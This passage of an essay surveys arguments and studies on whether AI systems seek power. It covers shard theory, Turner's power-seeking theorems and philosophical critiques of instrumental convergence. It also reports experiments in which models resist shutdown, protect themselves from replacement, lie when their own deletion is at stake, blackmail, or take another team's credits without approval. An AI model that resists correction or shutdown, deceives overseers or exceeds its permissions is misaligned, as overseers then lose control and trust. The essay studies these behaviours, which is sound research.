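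To show that the theory could be proved wrong, they invented a claim that it would rule out, that tall sunflowers make people timid. They argued that no plausible history of rewards would produce such a shard. A commenter promptly suggested one, in which a person learns to be timid in nature and sunflowers strongly remind them of nature. The exchange shows how easily someone can construct a history after seeing the behavior.

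Another critic thought that most of the theory was true but old, and that its new vocabulary cut readers off from existing research. Competing drives do have a precedent in the lamprey, a primitive fish. Separate regions of its brain send competing signals to flee, build a nest or attach to a rock, and the striatum lets the strongest one through. The lamprey makes it more believable that competing drives can control an animal's behavior, but its drives come largely from evolution, so we can learn little from them about what gradient descent will produce.

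Researchers can study how training changes behavior without deciding what a shard is. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a model's traits more common during training with rewards. Researchers could use such measurements to check whether rewards in one kind of task strengthen a trait only in that kind of task or also in others.

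### Drives that can plan

Even if shard theory is right, some shards might behave much like ordinary goals. Pope and Turner think most shards are about as simple as a thermostat, but they allow that others may use the system's model of the world to steer the future. The shopper who stays out of the sweets aisle has a shard of this kind. It acts before the temptation appears, controlling which other shards become active.

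Shards that plan can also protect themselves. Pope and Turner imagine a pill that would make you 10% more comfortable with murder. You would refuse it because you would foresee more murders, and your present shards weigh against futures like that. Bostrom argued that a machine with an explicit top goal would preserve that goal for the same reason. The argument also works for a person with no top goal, as long as some of their drives can compare possible futures. People don't protect every drive, though. Many people who are afraid of spiders would gladly take a pill to stop being afraid, and someone can love donuts while wishing they didn't.

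The danger from a planning shard depends partly on how often it is active. Suppose a coding model has a drive to get programs working that is active only while it writes code. That drive might lead the model to resist being interrupted mid-job, but could hardly lead it to hide its intentions for years, because the drive would be inactive for most of that time, such as during conversations about recipes or tax returns. A drive that was active whenever the model made any plan could lead it to hide its intentions that long, and would differ little from a final goal, even if other drives sometimes outweighed it. Training on long projects that mix many kinds of work seems more likely to produce such broad drives than training on short, separate tasks, because the same aim has to stay active as the work changes.

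## Seeking power without maximizing a utility function

Alex Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, had earlier worked on whether capable agents tend to seek power whatever their goals. His first results covered only agents that maximize reward perfectly. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped that requirement. If their theorem applies to neural networks, training could tend to produce power-seeking systems even if they have no utility function and aren't especially good at maximizing anything.

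### Power as having options

The earlier work, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They studied simple worlds with a finite number of states, in which a reward function gives each state a number. To measure how much power a state gives an agent, they averaged over many possible reward functions, asking how much reward the agent could collect from that state under each one. As a formula,

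POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [ V_R(*s*) − R(*s*) ]

where R is a reward function, V_R(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent can no longer affect where it is now. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

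Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An agent in a dead end gets the same reward forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can settle in either of two states will pick the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards. If it can choose among 99 states, its power is 99/100.

Being switched off is a dead end in this sense. Turner and colleagues considered agents that care only about their average reward in the very long run. They proved that if such an agent has at least two other states to settle in, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid being switched off. "Most" here means that if we take any reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards, more of the shuffled versions favor staying on than favor shutdown.

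### Six versions of Pac-Man

Trained networks are rarely optimal at complicated tasks, so Turner and Tadepalli studied other ways of making decisions. Their main example is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can finish with either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways.

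| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | A maximizer picks | A minimizer picks | Chance that a satisficer survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost | apple | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost | cherry | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | apple | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | ghost | 100% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | cherry | 50% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | ghost | 100% |

The maximizer dies under two of the assignments and survives under four. So does the minimizer, which always picks the outcome with the lowest utility. The satisficer picks at random among all outcomes worth at least 3, so it doesn't try to get as much utility as possible. It is never more likely to die than to survive.

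Averaged over the six assignments, each of the three agents survives two-thirds of the time, because two of the three outcomes require Pac-Man to be alive. An agent that ignored the utilities and picked an outcome at random would survive just as often. None of the three agents values survival for its own sake, and how hard they maximize doesn't change the average.

### Retargetable decisions

To generalize the example, call the smaller set of outcomes A (here, the ghost) and the larger set B (the cherry and the apple). A decision rule takes some parameter θ, which in the table is the list of utilities, and produces a probability of ending up in each set. The rule is retargetable from A to B if we can switch its choice by rearranging θ. More exactly, Turner and Tadepalli require *n* rearrangements that meet three conditions for every θ that favors A:

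1. Each rearrangement turns θ into a setting that favors B.
2. Each new setting is one of those under consideration.
3. Two different rearrangements never produce the same new setting, even if they start from different ones.

The theorem is that, among all the rearrangements of any given θ,

(number of settings that favor B) ≥ *n* × (number of settings that favor A)

The proof works by counting. Every setting that favors A leads to *n* settings that favor B, and condition 3 ensures that we never count one of these twice. For the maximizer, we can swap the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's, so *n* is 2. The theorem then correctly implies that at least twice as many settings favor survival as favor death.

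The parameter needn't be a list of utilities. One of the choosers in the paper takes a whole number from 1 to 6, goes to the ghost if the number is 1, and otherwise goes for the fruit. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers sends it to the fruit instead, so *n* is 5. The random chooser also qualifies, because none of its settings favor the ghost, so none need to be switched. A stubborn chooser that always goes to the ghost does not qualify, because no rearrangement changes what it does.

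Condition 2 matters for real systems. Suppose whoever sets the utilities always gives the ghost a utility of 10. Swapping that utility with another outcome's produces a setting that nobody would use, so the theorem doesn't apply, and a Pac-Man that maximizes utility dies every time.

The theorem shows that this part of the paperclip argument doesn't need maximization, since it also covers satisficers and even a chooser controlled by an arbitrary number. But it is about one choice among a set of outcomes. It gives no reason to think that an agent that goes right today to get a cherry will still want cherries tomorrow.

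### Retargeting a training process

For a neural network, θ could be something the developers set before training, such as how much reward each result earns. Training then produces a policy that depends on θ and partly on chance. Turner and Tadepalli therefore treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the resulting policy. If the researchers who trained the mouse to find cheese had rewarded it for finding something else, it would probably have behaved differently, but changing the reward after training would not have changed its behavior.

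This is why the theorem might apply even to a network that is a bundle of shards. It is enough that different rewards would have produced networks that bring about different outcomes, even if the network contains no goal that someone could edit.

Turner and Tadepalli analyzed an example based on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. They asked whether the player would leave the first room, using proofs and informal arguments rather than training any new players. An agent that could look ahead 1,000 steps and steer towards the final screen with the highest reward would have far more possible screens if it left, because rooms, scores and items can combine in so many ways. If 50 final screens were possible inside the first room and 50,000 outside it, *n* would be 1,000.

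Real learning algorithms can't look that far ahead, and some aren't retargetable at all. DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to train a player that leaves the first room. It never comes across the rewards outside, so rearranging them doesn't change what it learns. A better algorithm might explore the next three rooms, where there is a sword. If it trains a player that stays in the first room for the key, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two rewards would then produce a player that goes out to get the sword. Go-Explore, an algorithm that solved the game, explores better still, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be even more retargetable.

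They speculate that this is a general pattern. A training method is often impressive because developers can use it to get many different results, so better methods should produce stronger tendencies to seek power. In 2022 they thought existing agents were safe only because those agents couldn't learn the complicated series of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes.

### What the theorem counts

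The theorem can lead to opposite conclusions about the same choice, depending on what we treat as an outcome. The player in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible first moves: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose every move except down is fatal. If a rule assigns a reward to each *move* and picks the move with the highest reward, at least four times as many reward settings lead it to choose a fatal move as lead it to choose down. If the rule assigns rewards to where the player ends up, most settings lead it to choose down, because a living player can reach more places. Turner and Tadepalli point out this difference, and consider systems retargetable only over moves less worrying but also less useful.

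Turner has also shown that the tendency disappears if utilities can depend on everything the agent does, as in Shah's example of the twitching robot. Suppose a game has four buttons, and a dead player can keep pressing them without effect. After the first press of a ten-press game, there are 4⁹ = 262,144 ways to continue, whether or not that press was fatal. If each sequence of presses can have its own utility, a fatal first press is best under as many assignments of utilities as a safe one. Survival has an advantage only if utilities depend on what the player sees, because the screen never changes after death. So the theorem, like Wentworth and Lorell's, must restrict what the agent can care about.

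The philosopher David Thorstad bases an objection on this dependence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), he imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave, and it can do only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the results of Turner and colleagues imply that most reward functions favor going there. Developers could then remove the danger by telling their AI about Dreamland.

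The natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are nearly the same and value them nearly equally. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply but argues that it also undermines the original result. If an agent would treat a thousand states of counting sheep much like one shutdown state, then shutdown being only one state is a poor reason to expect the agent to avoid it.

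A defender could answer by counting only the differences that a reward might depend on. Developers reward features they can observe, such as how much iron and coal an agent has collected in a mining game, rather than assigning a separate reward to every possible state of the world. If no plausible reward depends on the number of sheep, Dreamland counts as one outcome, while a world with iron and coal offers several. Turner has worked out a version of the theorems for rewards of this kind.

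This seems a good answer to Dreamland, but it requires us to know which features training could make a network's goals depend on before we can count anything. The sign of the reward also matters. If an agent loses points for every resource it holds, it learns to discard them all, and shuffling the penalties only changes which resources it has the strongest incentive to discard. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues more generally that results with such substantial assumptions about goals or environments give limited support to the claim that power helps with a wide range of goals.

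### From counting goals to predicting a trained network

Once we have settled what to count, the theorem gives the share of settings that lead to power-seeking. The probability that developers end up with one of those settings could be very different. If developers choose one of the two fatal assignments in the Pac-Man table 90% of the time, a maximizing Pac-Man will usually die, even though four of the six assignments favor survival. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

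Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for training. They assume that an agent's learned goal is a reward function, which may differ from the one its developers used. A goal is "training-compatible" if everything the agent did in training was optimal for that goal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both training-compatible. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

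Krakovna and Kramar then consider an unfamiliar situation in which the agent can either shut down or carry on. It gets the reward for shutting down only once, but it can revisit some other states. Suppose shutdown is worth 10 to the agent and another state is worth 3, and that all its future visits to that state count as two after discounting. Carrying on is then worth 3 × 2 = 6, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, carrying on is worth 10 × 2 = 20 and shutting down is worth 3, so the agent carries on. Training never included either state, so both goals fit the agent's behavior in training equally well. If the agent can revisit *n* states like this, at least *n* out of every *n* + 1 compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown, which is at least 99% of them when *n* is 99.

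Krakovna and Kramar list several assumptions behind their calculation. The agent has to learn a goal and act optimally on it in the new situation, so their result again requires a maximizer, which the 2022 theorem did not. The new situation must not lead back to anything the agent saw in training, and shutdown must also be new to the agent. Their result therefore wouldn't cover an AI trained to accept being switched off. Most importantly, training must pick a goal at random from all the compatible ones.

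Thorstad argues against this kind of assumption with an example about his own values. Suppose he can help an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, rob her (−100), blackmail her (−150), or murder her (−500). There are 24 ways to assign these four values to the four actions, and 18 of them make a crime the best choice. But he isn't law-abiding by luck, because his values weren't assigned at random. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the number of assignments that favor crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. He thinks the same is true of an intelligent AI with some capacity to learn values and reasonably good, though imperfect, training.

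Turner later came to doubt what such counts show. In his dissertation, Turner (2022) wrote that his theorems suggested an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", because most goals conflict with ours. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) regretted spending thousands of hours proving power-seeking theorems and joked that he was an expert on "irrelevant counting arguments". The post mainly criticized a related argument that training will probably produce an AI that schemes against its developers because more of the possible goals that score well belong to schemers than to honest systems.

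He compared this to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums. Almost every function that gets all 992 examples right gives wrong answers nearly everywhere else, because the examples don't restrict its answers for the other pairs. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would be useless on new problems, but networks trained this way do learn to add. Training strongly favors some of the functions that fit the data over others, and we can't find out which by counting them.

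This weakens the prediction that trained systems will avoid shutdown, but it isn't evidence that they will accept shutdown. Training also favored one compatible goal over another in CoinRun, and the favored goal was one the developers didn't want. Researchers need to know which goals training favors, and they can't learn that from the theorems or the addition example.

Turner also limited his optimism to systems that learn mainly by predicting text, with light further training on human feedback. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* asked about training an AI for a very long time on tasks where the reward depends on results. Turner replied that this could be a very bad idea, because "You train for agency, you might well get agency", though he didn't think it would obviously lead to catastrophe. Companies now train their leading models to carry out long tasks as agents, so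 this exception has become important.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the theorems as describing tendencies across possible goals, and leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems represent being shut down as something bad. Counting a system's options can't settle this, because training can change what the system does without changing its options. After Kutasov and colleagues retrained Claude Sonnet 4, it misbehaved far less often in tests that offered the same choices as before.

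### From keeping options open to taking control

Even if most trained systems avoided shutdown, it wouldn't follow that they would take control from people. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents that care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. But they wrote that they did not yet formally understand when, or whether, seeking power in their sense leads to disempowering anyone else. Their models have one agent moving between states, and other people appear only as part of the environment, if they appear at all.

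Thorstad distinguishes between what would be useful to an agent and what it would pursue, and he thinks the theorems support the wrong step of the argument. Evidence that an AI would avoid shutdown answers the objection that we could simply switch off an AI that was trying to take over, but it doesn't show that the AI would try to take over in the first place. He also points out that the theorems use "power" in a weak sense, in which an AI that wants to save the whales gains power whenever it gets into a better position to save them.

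One could argue that an AI will take resources from humans to keep as many options open as possible. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's reply that disempowering people might close off options, because it could leave fewer agents to interact with. How much this would deter an AI depends on its goals. A paperclip maximizer that could run its own mines and factories would lose very little, unlike an AI that makes scientific discoveries with human colleagues.

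Avoiding shutdown isn't always a bad sign either. In Turner and Tadepalli's example, we would want a robot that makes maps to protect itself from being deactivated while it works. The robot could keep more outcomes reachable by charging its battery before it sets out, or by disabling its owner's remote control, so a count of reachable outcomes could favor both. The count doesn't measure whether the robot has learned to care about its owner's wishes, or how much mapping it would give up to respect them.

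## From power being useful to an AI pursuing it

Almost everyone would find more money useful, but few people would rob a bank to get it, even if they were sure they'd get away with it. Thorstad uses this example to show why we can't infer what an agent will pursue from what would help it. He values money, but he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He might bend these principles now and then, but he wouldn't abandon them for a large gain.

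He separates three claims that people often treat as one:

1. Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

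Bostrom inferred the second claim from the first, but the paperclip story depends on the third. Thorstad hopes to get his salary every month, so he pursues money in a harmless way. Far fewer people pursue money at serious expense to others, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thinks people don't try partly because they expect to fail, but also because most of them don't find world domination appealing.

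Whether an AI would harm people to get more depends on how strongly it cares about anything that counts against harming them. The example doesn't require several separate drives, since a single utility function could include money, fairness and other people's welfare. An AI with several drives could still find that they all favor taking more, as with the one that wanted both paperclips and staples.

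Thorstad describes two ways an AI's values might fail to rule out disempowering humans. In catastrophic underweighting, the AI gives human disempowerment far too little weight. In rapid swamping, it values something else so much that a feasible amount of it outweighs the harm. Suppose a medical AI values each cure at 1 and human disempowerment at −1 billion. If taking over the world's laboratories would let it cure 10 billion more people, and each cure counts as much as the last, taking over has a net value of 9 billion. If additional cures count for less and less, so that their total value never exceeds 500 million, the net value of taking over is always negative.

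Thorstad accepts that training will often produce slightly wrong goals, such as being too fond of people drinking green tea, but he doubts that it will produce goals as wrong as these. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but people often do things they know are wrong, and an AI might too.

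### What an agent with random desires would choose

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, similarly distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him do what he wants, but he probably won't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people have told him that a superintelligence would face smaller downsides. He replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't call the downsides small without assuming something about the agent's desires. This seems only partly right, because the downsides also depend on the risk of failure, which is lower for a more capable agent.

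Gallow then grants Bostrom's assumptions for the sake of argument. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent that maximizes expected utility and whose desires we should treat as a random draw from all possible desires. If Sia makes only one choice, between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either, because there are as many ways to want what the first action brings about as to want what the second does.

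He finds three exceptions to this even-handedness. The first is that, when Sia has at least three options, she is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. A gamble's expected utility averages over many results, some of which she likes and some of which she doesn't, so it tends to fall in the middle. An action with a predictable result is more likely to be the best option or the worst, and she picks the best.

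The second exception is a preference for having more choices later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, offered one a day over the next four days. She takes today's prize only if she prefers it to all the others. If each of the five is equally likely to be her favorite, she waits with probability 4/5.

The third is a tendency to keep her desires. Suppose she can keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make her choose *a*. This gives three possible results: *a* with her old desires, *b* with her old desires, and *a* with new ones. If each is equally likely to be the one she now likes best, she keeps her desires two times out of three. This supports Bostrom's argument about goal preservation more than it supports his other arguments. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality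 doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. An agent that wants only to deliver a carton of milk quickly would waste time by gathering resources first. A bias towards further choices can also work against survival. If the safe option leaves no further choices and Russian roulette leads to another choice five times out of six, that bias can favor roulette.

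He also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion favor round numbers, so they are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either. He concludes that these biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly, and that we need evidence about which desires real systems will have.

### When power is a good prediction

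The philosopher Christian Tarsney reaches a more favorable conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. In the simplest of his definitions, one position gives an agent more power than another if the agent could bring about everything it could from the other position, and more. This includes gambles as well as certain outcomes. Tarsney proves that an expected utility maximizer with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If that position expands what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would accept some sacrifice or risk to reach it.

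Survival roughly fits this definition, because an agent that stays alive can still do nothing, with much the same result as if it had died. Money and computing power expand nearly all of an agent's abilities. But most real choices involve giving something up, so neither position includes everything the other offers.

Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets one of the other nine at random. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the others at about 8%.

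| Agent | Chance of an outcome it likes if it rules one out | Chance if it boosts one |
|---|---|---|
| Likes nine of the ten outcomes | 100% | 92% |
| Likes only one of them | 11% | 25% |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one outcome it dislikes, while the agent that is hard to please wants help getting the one outcome it likes. We can't tell which position an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

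This problem mostly disappears if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with that much power could get almost everything that any other position offers. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence may predict little about AI systems that live among many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things they might want. It predicts much more about a system that could take control of everything, like the one in the paperclip story.

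Even then, the prediction applies to expected utility maximizers. Tarsney calls it a substantive assumption that an agent is one, and he is skeptical of the argument that any sufficiently optimized agent must behave like one. He also assumes that the agent is certain its utilities won't change. This matters for a system with several drives, because having more options serves its present drives only if it will still use those options well after its drives change. A shopper might stay out of the sweets aisle because she expects to choose badly there. A system whose drives changed with the situation could turn down power for the same reason, if it could foresee the change.

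Seeking power also doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza who are so accommodating that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes a contest when people want different things and won't give way, as humans presumably wouldn't if an AI wanted the planet's iron.

### Why restraint has to hold in new situations

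An AI could also dislike seeking power. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so this possibility needn't change the overall tendency. But developers know something about their systems, because they train them to accept human control. Tarsney's other point, which applies more directly to this case, is that if agents tend to seek power by default, developers have to remove that tendency, and it is hard to be very confident before release that they have succeeded.

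Thorstad's restraint about banks came from decades of living among other people, but an AI has to learn its restraint in training. Developers can't safely test it by giving it a real opportunity to take over the world, so its first real opportunity will differ from anything in training. Restraint can fail to carry over to new situations, as Anthropic found with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a system with several drives, the drive against harming people might be active when a user asks about ethics but inactive in the middle of a long accounting job.

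Small failure rates can also add up. If an AI's restraint holds 99.9% of the time, and it faces 1,000 separate opportunities to misbehave, the chance that it never does is

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

Real opportunities aren't independent in this way. Copies of a model have the same parameters, so if one copy fails to show restraint in some situation, all the others may fail in it too. But most lapses would be minor, and an AI that seriously harmed people once would still be far from controlling them.

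Thorstad expects unwanted goals to become less common as systems get more capable and train on a wider range of situations, as happens with people. Anthropic's success with training on ethical advice lends this view some support. But even if restraint usually carries over to new situations, a single failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe if the AI is able to take over the world.

### Shortcuts that would help but break the rules

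Researchers can test the step from usefulness to pursuit by giving an AI something useful that it isn't supposed to take. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, did this with ten language models working as agents in simulated office computer systems. In one of their seven tasks, the agent had to keep a budget shortfall from slowing down a cloud service. It could reduce the service's usage and ask for more money, or take another team's credits without the required approval. Some of the other shortcuts involved keeping a process running after it should have stopped, which is closer to the survival drive Omohundro described, and some were ordinary corner-cutting.

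The researchers tried to make the tasks mundane so that the models wouldn't treat them as fiction. They wrote eight versions of each task and ran every model three times on every version, for 1,680 runs in all. Models took the shortcut in 5.1% of those runs, but the rate depended heavily on the conditions.

| Version of the task | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route works | 1.9% |
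| Same, but the task is critically important | 1.9% |
| Rules are vague | 6.7% |
| Rules allow the shortcut | 8.1% |
| Rules allow the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 0.5% |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route doesn't work | 17.6% |

In the first row, the shortcut would have helped in every run, but the models used it in only about one in fifty. The difference between the fourth and fifth rows suggests that when models did take the shortcut, they did so partly because it was useful. The last row shows that they took it more often when it was the only way to finish the job, though they still left it alone more than four times out of five. When the official route failed in the budget task, GPT-5.5 reported that it was still short of credits and left the job unfinished. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, took 500 credits from the other team and said that the finance department would reconcile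 the accounts later.

Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for two-thirds of the cases, with rates of about 17% each. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. A small follow-up tested the Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common, with the official route blocked. They took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. These models seem to have had some inclination to follow the rules, which a small change in the situation could strengthen.

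Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users' interests. In most cases where a model took a shortcut, it had tried the official route first. The models always stood to gain something small, like cloud credits or a finished report, so the results are relevant to Goal Pursuit but provide little evidence about Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

### Decisions about the agent's own future

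Tests of whether models resist shutdown have found much higher rates. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), the safety organization Palisade Research ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models in 2025. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, interfered with their own shutdown to finish a task. The highest rate was 97%, despite instructions not to interfere. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite later analysis suggesting that ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to wording explain much of this behavior.

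*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models from before mid-2025 and judged self-preservation "weakly plausible". That rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability that models have the trait. One of the two self-preservation studies it reviewed put 16 models in crises where a harmful action was the only way to protect their goal. A model might treat such a crisis as a puzzle and take the harmful action because it is the only solution. Uuk and colleagues concluded that neither study could rule out role-playing or instruction-following.

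*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that makes these explanations easier to separate. A simulated person raises a problem and leaves the agent to make a decision that affects its own future. In one scenario, an agent in a hospital pharmacy discovers that its own dose checks are faulty. It should file a safety report, but doing so will lead to its deactivation. The researchers ran 15 models through 142 scenarios in 6,944 conversations. Another model judged what the agent said and did, and a program checked whether the agent had taken the necessary step.

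Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of the conversations, and in 70% of those cases the step never happened. The rates ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61%, while Claude Opus 5.5, from the same developer, had one of the lowest rates. So developers can build models that rarely behave this way in these tests, though a low rate doesn't guarantee the same restraint in a more tempting situation.

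These rates are higher than those in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tests, partly because Zhang and colleagues used a broader measure. They counted any behavior that prevented, delayed or reversed the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, for any reason. They also counted cases where the agent objected and then complied. Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the person in 43% of its cases, which might be reasonable. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cases were more serious, since nearly nine in ten prevented the step. It also had one of the two highest rates in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tests.

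Agents resisted most often, 69% of the time, when the decision was about giving up computing power or access to other systems. Resistance to shutdown ranked near the middle of the nine types of decision. This looks like the interest in resources that Bostrom predicted, but some types had only two scenarios, so the order could change with more scenarios.

The results also weaken Thorstad's argument, which relies on what GPT-4o said it would do. When agents showed self-preservation, their words matched their actions in only 43% of cases. In another 35%, the agent said it would take the step but didn't.

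### Role-play, obedience and drives of the model's own

A model might resist shutdown because it is acting out a familiar story about a robot, because it can't finish an assigned task if it is switched off, or because training left it with a drive to continue. Researchers can't tell from a single transcript which explanation is correct. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) warns that choosing to keep running in a test doesn't show that the model has a self-preservation motive. But the three explanations predict different behavior when the scenario changes.

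An agent protecting its task should resist less when the work will get done without it, while an agent protecting itself should resist less when it has less to lose. Zhang and colleagues tested both predictions by changing one feature of a scenario at a time and recording the reasons agents gave for resisting.

| Change to the scenario | Cases citing the agent's own fate | Cases citing the task |
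|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 12% |
| The agent faces restrictions instead of permanent deletion | 3% | 12% |
| The work will get done without the agent | 10% | 6% |
| The person guides the agent's first steps | 10% | 6% |

The percentages are shares of all conversations. A model's stated reason can differ from what causes its behavior, but here the reasons changed as we would expect if they were roughly accurate. The agents seem to have resisted for at least two reasons. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted about as often whatever the researchers changed.

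Resistance for the sake of a task still supports part of the paperclip argument, because Bostrom's factory AI also got its goal from people. The shortcuts that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues studied are mostly of this kind, and models rarely took them when they didn't help. But a model may stop pursuing a goal once the task is done. A model that takes credits to keep a cloud service running has no obvious reason to keep collecting them after it has met the deadline, whereas the factory AI always has a reason to make more paperclips.

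Role-play is harder to rule out. If models were copying dramatic stories about AI, they should resist more when the scenario is more dramatic. But when Zhang and colleagues exaggerated the consequences into a disaster, the share of conversations in which self-preservation blocked the necessary step fell from 24% to 18%. In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tests, adding an existential threat to a critically important task made almost no difference.

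Models also often recognize that they are being tested. Kimi K3 described its situation as probably a test in 95% of the conversations for which the researchers had its written reasoning, and it still showed self-preservation in 29% of them. In an earlier study of blackmail that Zhang and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it said it was an evaluation. This doesn't fit the idea that models misbehave only because they know nothing is at stake. A subtler kind of role-play could still explain much of this behavior, since a model might have learned to be a character that wants to survive in every setting. In that case, it would make little practical difference whether we called the behavior role-play or a drive.

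The best evidence that models bring a drive of their own to a task comes from pairs of scenarios that differ only in whether the agent itself has something to lose. Agents were dishonest in 24% of conversations when honest work would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when it would change nothing. In another pair, they were dishonest in 21% of conversations when their work would help people monitor them, and in 7% when it would help monitor another agent or a human. Loyalty to a task is hard to credit for these differences, because the task was the same in both scenarios of each pair.

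The written reasoning of one model, gpt-oss-120b, also supports this. In 35 of its 79 cases of self-preservation, the reasoning was mainly about its own survival, and the model told the person so in only 17 of those 35. When the agent faced restrictions instead of deletion, it mentioned its survival in 4% of conversations, compared with 45–67% under the other conditions.

Training can produce such a drive even if developers did not intend it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers deliberately trained on short answers presenting the model's continued operation as worth preserving. In one answer, to the question "Are you alive?", the model says that it isn't alive biologically and that shutting it down would lose context and unfinished work. A model trained on such answers later argued against its own replacement in longer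 conversations, for instance as a university help-desk assistant during a change of accounts. In that conversation it argued its case clearly but did not refuse to cooperate or lie.

Models may also carry a concern for protecting things from being lost into new situations, where it can look like self-preservation. In another of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a person asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. Agents resisted in 10% of conversations, and in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Just telling the person about the notes didn't count as resistance. In a scenario about cutting costs, agents protected an ordinary piece of software at least as often as they protected themselves.

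The clinic's notes complicate Thorstad's comparison with the bank. Concern for other people stops him from taking the money, but the same concern could lead an AI to resist being switched off if it believes that someone depends on it. When Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 resisted, they most often cited other people as the reason. They mostly objected openly, and in most cases the step still happened. Whether concern for others makes an AI safer depends on what the AI does after a person overrules its objection.

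## Whether model failures follow a consistent aim

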